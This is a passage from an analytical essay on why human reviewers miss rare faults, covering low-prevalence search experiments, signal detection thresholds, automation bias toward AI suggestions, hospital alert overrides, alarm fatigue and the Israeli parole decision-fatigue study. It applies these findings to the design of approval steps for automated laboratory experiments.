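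Wolfe and colleagues proposed that a long run of correct "nothing here" answers teaches people to stop searching sooner. Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff suggested in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* that people often do see the rare tool but have already pressed the wrong key. They showed 20 young adults 1,400 images each. Half of the participants could reverse their last answer by pressing a key during the next image.

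| Images containing a tool | Missed, no correction possible | Missed before corrections | Missed after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When participants could correct their answers, the effect of rarity was no longer statistically significant. Even participants who couldn't correct an answer slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them they were wrong. A laboratory could give reviewers time to correct such slips by holding each approved experiment until they have decided on the next one.

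I doubt that slips explain everything, partly because people in the experiment answered in under three seconds on average. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a protocol is less likely to approve it by reflex. Fleck and Mitroff also acknowledge later work by Wolfe's group in which penalties for answering too fast slowed people down but left miss rates fairly high. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) still describes the effect as stubborn.

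The rarity of each kind of fault may matter, as well as the overall fault rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used millions of trials from a baggage-search game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A fault as rare as those in the second group would turn up fewer than three times in a campaign of 1,920 experiments. A reviewer who reliably catches wrong volumes might therefore still miss an explosive combination that appears only once.

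Whether people miss more targets when targets are rare may depend on feedback. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) had people search for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 80% or 20% of the displays. The 106 participants who learned after each answer whether they were right missed more Ts when they were rare. The 98 who got no feedback didn't reliably miss more, but they reported more Ts that weren't there. Cox suggests that without feedback, people suspect they are missing targets and so become more willing to report one.

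Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, and their participants still missed tools more often when they were rare. But they told participants before each set of 200 images how common tools would be, and this difference may matter. Perhaps people relax when they are confident that faults are rare, however they come to believe it.

### Sensitivity and the threshold for objecting

In signal detection theory, the detection rate depends on sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell faulty items from sound ones, and on the criterion, which is how suspicious an item has to look before the person reports it. A reviewer can therefore stop fewer faults because their criterion has risen, even if their sensitivity hasn't changed.

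Suppose a reviewer's suspicion of each proposal can be scored. Scores average 0 for sound proposals and 2 for faulty ones, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A reviewer who refuses everything above 1 catches 84% of the faulty proposals and wrongly refuses 16% of the sound ones. If the reviewer raises the threshold to 2, detection drops to 50% and wrong refusals to about 2%. The proposals look as suspicious as before, but the reviewer is now more willing to approve them.

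That move can be quite rational. If *s* is the distance between the two averages (psychologists write it d′), *b* is the base rate of faults, and a missed fault costs *R* times as much as a wrong refusal, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is

*s*/2 + (1/*s*) · ln[(1 − *b*) / (*bR*)].

If *s* = 2 and a missed fault counts as much as a wrong refusal, the best threshold is 1 when half the proposals are faulty and 3.3 when 1% are. At 3.3 the reviewer catches only about 10% of the faults. Out of 1,000 proposals with ten faulty ones, this reviewer makes between nine and ten mistakes on average, while someone who approves everything unread makes ten. The best threshold for these proposals drops back to 1 only if a missed fault counts 99 times as much as a wrong refusal. A manager who asks reviewers simply to be accurate, or who complains about every needless delay, is therefore asking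 them to approve nearly everything.

Fleck and Mitroff's results fit this account well. Without corrections, false alarms fell from 0.70% to 0.06% as tools became rarer. In the bell-curve model, the separation between images with and without tools is about 3.7 at both tool frequencies, so only the threshold moved. Those estimates rest on only about seven false alarms in one block and six in the other. The correction key also showed that many misses were slips of the hand, which have the same effect in the model as a stricter threshold.

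Researchers have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become less sensitive to signals or stricter about reporting them. According to Klein and Feltmate, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion and no loss of sensitivity, while J. Mackworth and Taylor, using a clock hand that paused, found that sensitivity fell. More than ten studies in a later review supported Broadbent and Gregory's finding. *Vigilance and Target Detection* concludes that real losses of sensitivity seem to occur only in very demanding tasks, such as those with faint signals, a fast pace or a heavy load on memory.

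A third possibility is that the person has stopped looking. Someone who daydreams for a minute reports no signals, real or false, and in the totals this looks much like a stricter criterion. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) cites recent studies that modelled lapses separately. One linked the decline to lost sensitivity, a stricter criterion and lapses, but later studies using the same approach confirmed only the last two.

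A laboratory can partly separate these by seeding faults of different sizes and counting wrong refusals as well as misses. A reviewer with a strict threshold for refusing will let a doubtful concentration through but still stop a volume ten times too large for the well, while a reviewer who isn't looking will miss both.

### Whether trained professionals do better

Experts also missed more cancers when cancers were rare. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 specialist radiologists at an American hospital. They spread the additions over nine months so that cancers stayed at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found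 seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient was waiting. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the result, because it should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That seems right, but a clinic also has interruptions and a queue, which might have affected the result.

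A change of threshold doesn't seem to fully explain the gap. False positives were 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic. On the bell-curve model, radiologists who got stricter by that much but saw equally well would have missed about 17% of the cancers in the clinic, but they actually missed 30%. This calculation is rough because the difference in false positives wasn't statistically significant, but it is consistent with the radiologists having searched less thoroughly in the clinic. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes evidence of less thorough searching in baggage screening, where people look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare.

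Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports similar effects among newly trained airport screeners and laboratory staff who read cervical cancer tests. By contrast, David Gur and colleagues found in 2003 that the share of diseased cases had no significant effect on radiologists' accuracy in a laboratory. They measured accuracy by the area under a curve that covers every possible threshold for calling a case diseased. Their result therefore shows that the radiologists' ability to tell diseased cases from healthy ones held up, but it can't rule out a change in the threshold they used. When Gur and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2008, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted in a way consistent with such a change.

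*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* is harder to reconcile with the other experiments, because even novices didn't miss rare lesions more often than common ones. The paper suggests that the task may have been too easy. If so, rarity should matter least when faults are easy to notice, and a laboratory could help its reviewers by making faults stand out, for example by printing the total volume beside the well's capacity.

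### Wrong advice from a machine

In the search experiments, nobody told participants the answer. A laboratory reviewer, however, sees proposals that the software has in effect already recommended, and a screening program may also mark some of them as doubtful.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simulated aircraft and watch its gauges. Some students had a computer that flagged events and recommended actions, and it was usually right. When the computer failed to flag an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, against about 3% for those without it. Besides these errors of omission, students with the computer made errors of commission, following its wrong recommendations about two-thirds of the time even though accurate gauges contradicted them.

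The omission errors suggest that when a screening program like those in the last section marks some proposals as doubtful, the others may look safe to a reviewer who still has to check them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues studied commission errors among professionals. They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. Experience helped a lot, but even very experienced radiologists were not a dependable check on wrong suggestions.

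The AI of 2023 is long out of date, but this experiment measured how people respond to a wrong suggestion, and better software may not change that. Better software does make wrong suggestions rarer, and going by the search experiments, people could then be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues randomised 44 doctors in Pakistan to two groups that diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. One group got sound recommendations throughout, while the other got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% with sound advice and 73% with the flawed set, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment, so the training evidently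 didn't fully protect the doctors from bad advice. If the errors didn't affect scores on the three cases with sound advice, they lowered scores on the other three by about 28 points.

Both of Qazi's groups had advice, so the trial can't show whether doctors would do better without it. Ethan Goh and colleagues tested this in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), randomising 92 doctors to manage written cases with or without GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case, so they don't seem to have been rubber-stamping its advice.

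The two trials are compatible. If a model is right most of the time, people who rely on it can do better on average and still do worse whenever it is wrong. The average may matter most to a doctor. A laboratory puts a person between the software and the robot to catch the software's errors, so Qazi's comparison is more relevant there.

### Carrying the results over to proposed experiments

All of these experiments had known correct answers. The experimenters knew when the pointer had skipped, and a biopsy or years of follow-up established the status of each mammogram. The results should carry over fairly directly to laboratory faults that can also be checked, such as a wrong volume or a missing reagent. But nobody may know whether an experiment can answer its question until long after it has run, if then. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about generative AI, whose output often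 has no single correct answer to check against. A laboratory can't count how often reviewers miss faults of this kind, and a reviewer's threshold for them is partly a matter of taste.

Reviewers also get lopsided feedback. A refused experiment never runs, so the reviewer doesn't find out whether refusing it was a mistake. An approved experiment with a subtle fault may produce data that look fine. The reviewer mostly learns that approved experiments went smoothly, which probably encourages confidence that faults are rare. Cox's participants who got no feedback became more suspicious, and it isn't clear whether partial feedback would make a reviewer more or less suspicious.

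The experiments also covered much less time than a reviewing job does. Fleck and Mitroff's sessions lasted about 80 minutes, and the radiologists' laboratory session lasted about three hours. Approving proposals every day for a year could make people worse at it through habituation or better through practice, and a single session can't show which.

Changing the approval unit also changes how often an approval contains a fault, and none of these experiments tested that effect. If 1% of experiments are faulty, independently of one another, a reviewer who approves them singly is right to pass 99 in 100. A plate of 96 has a 62% chance of containing at least one fault, and a plate of 384 has a 98% chance. A reviewer of whole plates should therefore expect to find faults, which ought to weaken the habit of passing everything. However, the reviewer still has to find the faulty wells, which remain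 1% of the total.

With larger units, reviewers may also miss a second fault after finding the first, a problem that single approvals mostly avoid. Wolfe describes a well-established effect in radiology, in which finding one abnormality in an image makes people less likely to report a second. Ending the search early is only one of several causes. A reviewer who finds a mislabelled well on a plate could miss the wrong solvent three rows down. Sending the plate back after the first fault and reviewing it again from the start could help, but it would require more reviews.

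People also miss things they aren't looking for. In another experiment that Wolfe describes, researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a stack of chest scans and asked 24 radiologists to search for lung nodules. Only four reported the gorilla. A campaign reviewer who works down a list of known hazards could just as easily overlook an unlisted one, and spending more hours on the same list wouldn't necessarily help.

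## Hospital records of overridden alerts and unanswered alarms

Most of the experiments in the last section lasted a few hours, but hospital records cover years of ordinary work. They show that doctors dismissed huge numbers of computer warnings and nurses left many bedside alarms unanswered. Researchers often blame fatigue for both. Ignored warnings are easy to count, but a laboratory would need to know how often staff were wrong to ignore them and why they did, which is much harder to find out.

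### How a prescribing alert works

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) studied alerts in 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor ordered a drug, the software checked it against the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 drug-interaction rules. If the combination was life-threatening, the doctor had to stop one of the drugs before going on. If it was likely to cause serious injury, the doctor could either cancel the order or override the alert by picking a reason from a list, such as "will monitor as recommended" or "patient has already tolerated combination". Less serious interactions produced a notice that didn't interrupt the doctor.

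For each override, Slight and colleagues could look up the patient, the two drugs, the date, the practice, the prescriber and the chosen reason, but these details don't show whether the prescriber read the alert.

The reason doctors select for an override isn't very reliable either. The most common one, given for 44% of the overrides in the study, was that they would monitor the patient. Slight and colleagues checked the charts for 121 of these cases and found that only 43 of the patients (36%) had been monitored. In another 80 cases, doctors picked "other" and left the explanation blank, but the notes contained a possible reason for 70 of them. Often the patient had taken both drugs before.

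A laboratory could easily have the same problem with conditional approvals. If a reviewer approves a reaction on the condition that someone watches the temperature, the approval record won't show whether anyone did.

### What an override rate leaves out

Doctors override most drug interaction alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies and estimated a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%). The share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% in one study to over 90% in another. A high override rate, like a high approval rate, is therefore a poor measure of how often people were wrong.

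In the primary care practices, Slight and colleagues judged 68.2% of the overrides they examined appropriate. They sampled eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so this isn't an estimate for typical doctors. The figure drops to 43% if an override counts as appropriate only when the doctor also did the follow-up it required, such as ordering a blood test.

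Standards differ even more between studies. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of drug-interaction alert overrides judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. Judges within each study usually agreed closely, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.97, but each research team wrote its own criteria, so this agreement shows only that the judges applied their team's criteria consistently.

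One study in that review covered six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, where staff overrode 88.5% of about 24,000 alerts. The table gives figures for each alert type. I calculated the last column by assuming that the overrides the researchers examined were typical of all overrides of that type.

| Type of alert | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Mistaken overrides per 1,000 alerts |
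|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 543 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 165 |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 139 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 121 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 20 |

Dose and kidney alerts have almost the same override rate, but mistakes are more than four times as common with dose alerts. Staff overrode very few alerts about older patients, and most of those overrides were wrong. These alerts led to the fewest mistakes, although they would look the worst-handled if judged only by the share of overrides that were appropriate. The dose figures come from only 41 overrides and the older-patient figures from only 21, so both are rough.

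A laboratory that audits only its reviewers' refusals, or only their approvals, could be misled in the same way.

### Harm after mistaken overrides

Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review looked at what happened to patients. In the Boston intensive care study, which did, two pharmacists independently judged whether each of 2,448 overrides was appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know those verdicts, searched the charts for injuries from the drugs involved. They found 16.5 potential or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. After adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override.

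This is good reason to think that mistaken overrides matter, but the sixfold difference is less reliable than it looks. Of the 56 events, 52 were only potential, meaning something else, such as the illness itself, could have caused them. Most of the serious events were cases of long QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The pharmacists' criteria included the patient's QT interval before the drug, so some patients in the "inappropriate" group may have started closer to the study's threshold for harm.

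The totals are also hard to reconcile with the separate rates for appropriate and inappropriate overrides. Patients received the drug after 1,636 of the overrides, and 56 events followed, or 3.4 per 100. This overall rate fits those two rates only if about 5% of the 1,636 overrides were inappropriate, but the pharmacists judged 18% of all overrides inappropriate. If 5% is right, the higher rate is based on about 13 events, and the other 43 followed overrides that the pharmacists considered appropriate.

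Other studies found little harm. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises a review of more than 47,000 overridden alerts in intensive care. The review found seven adverse drug events in its sample, and events were more likely when the override was a mistake. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) found no harm in 43 cases where staff had overridden a warning against a contraindicated pair of drugs. But even if the true rate of harm were 7%, a sample of 43 would show no harm about one time in twenty.

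*Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* describes the alerts' effect on patients as unproven. Its search found eight studies from more than three decades that compared care with and without interaction checking.

A laboratory could measure harm more easily than a hospital can. One scientist could re-examine a sample of approvals without knowing how the experiments turned out. Another, without seeing the first scientist's judgments, could record which experiments failed or had to be repeated. Experiments fail often enough in most laboratories that this wouldn't take years.

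### Volume, repetition and uninformative alerts

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians accept so few alerts. One is overload, in which clinicians get more information than they have time or attention to sort through. If that is the cause, acceptance should be lower among clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts. The other is desensitization, or habituation. If that is the cause, clinicians should accept a new alert most often early on and then steadily less often.

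Ancker and colleagues used records from January 2010 to June 2013 from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The 112 clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) received 1,266,325 reminders about care such as vaccines, cancer screening and diabetes tests, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The researchers couldn't check more than a million reminders and alerts by hand to see which were informative, so they counted repeats, which were those the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. For the median clinician, 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats.

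The table compares how often clinicians below and above the median on three measures accepted reminders. The last column gives the effect adjusted for the other factors.

| Measure | Acceptance, clinicians below the median | Acceptance, clinicians above the median | Adjusted effect on acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% | 30% lower for each extra reminder |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% | 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points |
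| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% | No significant effect |

These effects multiply. A clinician who went from three reminders per visit to six would accept 34% as large a share as before (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), and about 31% fewer reminders in total, despite receiving twice as many. If the association is causal, the number of reminders that clinicians accept peaks at about three per visit, and each additional reminder lowers it.

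The association may not be causal, though. Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not experimentally change the number of reminders. Low acceptance could also cause some of the high reminder counts. If a reminder comes back until someone acts on it, a clinician who declines many reminders will get more of them per visit, and more of them will be repeats. A laboratory's software could have the same effect by resubmitting refused experiments with small changes, giving the strictest reviewer the longest and most repetitive queue.

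Ancker and colleagues found no effect from total workload, but they measured workload by the number of patients and visits per year. By that measure, a clinician who works two frantic days a week can have a lighter workload than one who works five calm days. The result suggests that clinicians don't wear out in proportion to the number of patients they see in a year. It is weak evidence about a clinician with a full waiting room, or a reviewer with 384 proposals to get through in a morning.

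The number of interruptions doesn't seem to explain low acceptance on its own either. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders, by a factor of 1.9 for each extra alert. Ancker and colleagues hadn't expected this. If every interruption used up the same limited store of attention, clinicians who received more alerts would have been less likely to accept reminders.

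Ancker and colleagues also found no sign that clinicians became desensitized to new reminders, but this was a much smaller test. Only six reminders were new enough and common enough to follow over time, and they reached 46 clinicians. Acceptance was measured monthly, so if clinicians learned to ignore a reminder within its first week, the first month's average would hide most of the decline. Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study of alerts that asked doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial. Doctors' response rate fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so clinicians can become desensitized to a prompt over months, even if they didn't with these six.

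The drug alerts were hardly usable for either test because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left almost no room for acceptance to fall. Nurse practitioners accepted a much larger share than physicians did, but both rates were very low (0.9% and 0.2%).

Together, the results suggest that repetition and low information are more likely causes of ignored reminders than total workload. If so, it matters which sign-offs a laboratory removes. A plate often contains replicates, wells with identical contents that show how much a measurement varies. Asking the reviewer to approve each one separately adds prompts that contain nothing new. Approving each distinct set of contents once would reduce the number of prompts and lose very little information, much less than removing the same number of prompts at random.

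### What counts as alert fatigue

Ancker and colleagues measured acceptance, which fatigue might lower, rather than fatigue itself. Hardly anyone has measured fatigue directly. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews of alerts and found only one with a rule for deciding whether alert fatigue is present. That review used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, so by its rule more alerts always mean more fatigue, whatever clinicians do about them. Only three of the 22 reviews reported how many overrides were inappropriate.

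Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. A laboratory that seeds faults could use this definition almost unchanged, with each reviewer's detection rate in the first few weeks as the baseline. The definition would miss reviewers who were never attentive, because their baseline would already be low. Any decline caused by faults becoming harder to spot would also count as fatigue, unless the laboratory kept the difficulty of its seeded faults constant.

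Comparing override rates across types of alert may also help identify the cause. If clinicians override every type at a similarly high rate, fatigue is a plausible explanation. If the rates differ a lot, clinicians may be misjudging the importance of some alerts, or the alerts may be badly designed. In the Boston units, staff overrode 97% of kidney alerts but only 2% of alerts about older patients, so they were evidently not dismissing every alert.

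But this comparison can't rule out habituation. A doctor who has stopped noticing kidney alerts may still notice a rare alert that looks different. One would expect large differences between alert types if doctors had habituated to the most common alerts, but also if they had sensibly learned which alerts to trust.

Response times in a log can't show whether a doctor thought about an alert either, because a fast override can be reflexive or considered. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). One compared dismissing alerts to whack-a-mole. Others said they could recognise an alert from its title or colour and deal with it quickly and correctly, and many didn't think of this as fatigue. Some found an alert useful even when they overrode it at once, because it had made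 them think about the risk.

Several doctors told Newton and colleagues that they had broken the habit of clicking through alerts, for example after making a mistake or changing roles. One said the habit came back once nothing had gone wrong for a while. If laboratory reviewers are similar, the period just after an accident is a bad time to measure how well they usually review.

### How many bedside alarms need no action

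Bedside monitors sound an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing, oxygen level or blood pressure crosses a set limit. An alarm is actionable if it correctly reports the patient's condition and calls for treatment or a consultation. Klopfenstein, Flint and colleagues (2025), in *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*, cite research in which fewer than 23% of intensive care alarms were actionable. They counted more than 13 million alarms logged over less than two years in the intensive care units of their hospital in Berlin, even though the logs were complete for only one unit.

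The share is lower still on ordinary children's wards. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) quotes Amanda Schondelmeyer and colleagues, who report up to 152 alarms per patient per day in children's hospitals outside intensive care, with as few as 1% clinically important. At those rates, a nurse with four monitored patients would get about 25 alarms an hour, and an important one about every four hours. Spending two minutes on each alarm would take 51 minutes of every hour, leaving little time for patient care. When Schondelmeyer's team observed nurses on a children's ward, the nurses didn't respond to 67% of alarms.

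### Alarm counts and response times

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) tested whether non-actionable alarms slow nurses down. They put up to six small cameras in patients' rooms at a children's hospital and filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87.1% in intensive care and 99.0% on a general ward were non-actionable. For potentially critical alarms that sounded when no clinician was in the room, the researchers measured how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window or door. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

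| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care, median response | Intensive care, time to answer 90% | Ward, median response | Ward, time to answer 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| 30–79 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| 80 or more | 16.0 min | 32.0 min | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the median barely changed and was shortest in the group with the most alarms. The slowing there was among the slowest responses, with one alarm in ten going unanswered for more than an hour. A general loss of alertness should have slowed the typical response too, so the ward nurses may have kept answering some alarms promptly while leaving others for much longer.

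The study was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the patients were, and the intensive care group with the most alarms had only 27 responses. Bonafide and colleagues say alarm fatigue could explain their findings and that other factors need study.

The design also leaves open a simpler explanation than fatigue. The earlier alarms came from the same patient, so a nurse who had answered dozens of them might have concluded that this child kept kicking the sensor loose. That nurse would be slow to answer the child's next alarm but might answer other patients' alarms as quickly as ever. The evidence for fatigue would be much stronger if useless alarms from one patient also slowed the nurse's responses to others.

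A laboratory could run the same comparison when one reviewer handles proposals from two programs. If the first program starts sending many pointless warnings and the reviewer then misses more faults in the second program's proposals, the warnings are tiring the reviewer. If the reviewer misses more faults only in the first program's proposals, the reviewer has probably just stopped believing that program's warnings.

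### Which alarms nurses answer first

A larger video study by Bonafide's team, covering 100 patients and 38 nurses over 551 hours, found that nurses are good at picking out the alarms that matter. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* describes the study. Nurses answered actionable alarms in under a minute on average. They responded faster to lethal heart rhythms, to patients with complex conditions, and when no family member was at the bedside.

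Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that nurses took 1.2 minutes to answer alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They took 5.5 minutes if an earlier alarm from the same patient had needed an intervention, and 10.7 minutes if not. HealthDay (2017) reports that slow responses put none of the 100 patients in danger.

These results are reassuring, but they rest on few actionable alarms. HealthDay reports that half of 1% of more than 11,000 alarms were actionable, or about 55. The comparison could also be partly circular. In the team's 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if it led to an intervention, or if it should have led to one but staff missed or misread it. A nurse who arrives within a minute can give oxygen while the child's level is still low, but after ten minutes the child may have recovered, and the alarm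 may look as if it never needed action. If the later study used a similar definition, some alarms would have counted as actionable because a nurse responded promptly.

Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, filmed the rooms of ten infants in newborn intensive care at a Dutch hospital for nearly 2,400 hours and logged almost 6,000 critical alarms. When no nurse was already in the room, one came within 90 seconds for only 26% of alarms. A minute or more without enough oxygen can harm these infants, but the median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds and the median slow-heartbeat alarm six, so most of these alarms ended before a nurse could have reached the room.

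The odds that a nurse would respond to an alarm rose by 15% for every extra 20 seconds it lasted. Compared with a low-oxygen alarm, the odds of a response were 47% higher for a slow-heartbeat alarm and 65% lower for a ventilator alarm. Nurses responded faster to unstable infants than to those with chronic illness. In a questionnaire, nurses told Joshi and colleagues that they checked their handheld device and considered the infant's background before deciding whether to respond. Most considered critical alarms clinically relevant, and they didn't feel they got more than they could handle in a shift.

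So leaving an alarm unanswered is often a decision based on other information. A laboratory reviewer who approves proposals without reading each one could also be relying on other information, such as knowing that a particular assay is harmless at any concentration the robot can dispense. But the nurses have a second chance to notice a problem if the alarm keeps sounding or they see the waveform on the central screen. After approving a well, the reviewer may see no further sign of a problem until the data come back.

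In the Philadelphia study, nurses also responded slightly more slowly with each hour of the shift, and those with less than a year's experience responded faster than the rest. The slowing over the shift looks like tiredness. The difference by experience could be due to habituation over the years, or experienced nurses may know better which alarms can wait.

### Fatigue, justified disbelief and poor design

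A person may ignore a warning for at least three reasons: they are tired of warnings or used to them, they have good grounds for thinking this one is wrong, or they can't tell from the screen what it means. A log of overrides doesn't show which reason applied.

Doctors often have good reason to distrust alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* describes a review of 382 medication alerts in an emergency department, of which only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. The researchers had picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so alerts in general were probably relevant somewhat more often. Pharmaceutical Press cites an American estimate that alerts on 279,476 prescriptions prevented 402 adverse drug effects, or about one for every 700 prescriptions. A doctor who had seen only a few hundred alerts could reasonably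 doubt that they did any good.

Other alerts fail because of their design. In the Boston intensive care units, doctors who replaced one anticoagulant with another got a warning about giving both, because the software still counted the old drug as active. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a reminder to verify a patient's home medicines that appeared when physicians opened the task before the pharmacists had finished their part. Physicians would dismiss that reminder just as quickly if they were rested and attentive.

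The three causes also tend to change together, so they are hard to separate even when a hospital changes its whole system. In May 2015, the Boston hospital replaced its own prescribing software with a commercial product, and the number of alerts rose about fivefold. Poly and colleagues list override rates for its intensive care units, which rose from 56% to 92% for interaction alerts and from 46% to 84% for allergy alerts. It is unclear how much of this rise came from fatigue caused by volume, because the new product also dropped the tailoring meant to cut down on irrelevant alerts. It also showed alerts when doctors signed an order, instead of while they were still choosing the drug.

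The override rate for alerts about older patients instead fell from 87% to 2%, while the total number of alerts rose sharply. The later figure covers only the most serious of these alerts, so the two rates aren't strictly comparable. Even so, doctors too worn out by alerts to read them wouldn't have accepted nearly all of one kind. The Boston researchers suggest that these alerts were the most specific to the patient.

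To separate the causes, an experiment has to change one and hold the others constant. A hospital could, for example, make its alerts more accurate while keeping their number the same. Klopfenstein and colleagues say it is still unknown whether reducing non-actionable alarms, or making alarms more informative, reduces alarm fatigue. A validated questionnaire for alarm fatigue now exists, but they note that nobody has yet used it to test a remedy.

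A laboratory can more easily find out why reviewers ignore warnings, because it controls both the warnings and the faults. If reviewers keep approving proposals that the software has marked as doubtful, the laboratory could check a sample of those marks to see how many were right. If few were, the reviewers' disbelief may be justified, and the software needs work. If most were right, a test with fresh reviewers, like the one for faults hidden in a joint review, would help show whether the problem was the screen or the regular reviewers' attention.

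## Do decisions worsen with their order or the time of day?

A simpler possibility, which the hospital records don't rule out, is that making decisions is itself tiring, whatever the decisions are about. Psychologists call this decision fatigue. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, define it as a tendency towards less effortful decisions as the mental burden of earlier ones builds up. If the effect is strong, 1,920 separate sign-offs would tire a reviewer even if every proposal were different and interesting. That would be a good reason to approve whole campaigns instead.

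But people can put less effort into a decision without making it worse. To show that judgment deteriorates, a study has to establish that people's choices change as they decide more cases, that the later cases are similar to the earlier ones, and that the later choices are worse. Most of the research establishes only that choices change.

### The parole rulings

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) analysed 1,112 rulings that eight judges made over 50 days, mostly on requests for parole. A judge heard about 23 cases a day, spent about six minutes on each, and took two meal breaks, which divided the day into three sessions. Judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session. The share fell to nearly zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65% after the meal.

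Danziger and colleagues suggest that tired judges default to refusing because it is easier and leaves things as they are. Favourable rulings took longer than unfavourable ones (7.4 minutes against 5.2), and the written verdicts were nearly twice as long. The number of cases since the last break also predicted rulings better than the number of minutes. This hints that making decisions tired the judges more than the passage of time did, but the two measures rose together so closely that their effects are hard to separate. The study didn't measure how tired the judges were, and it can't distinguish the effect of rest from that of eating because every break included food.

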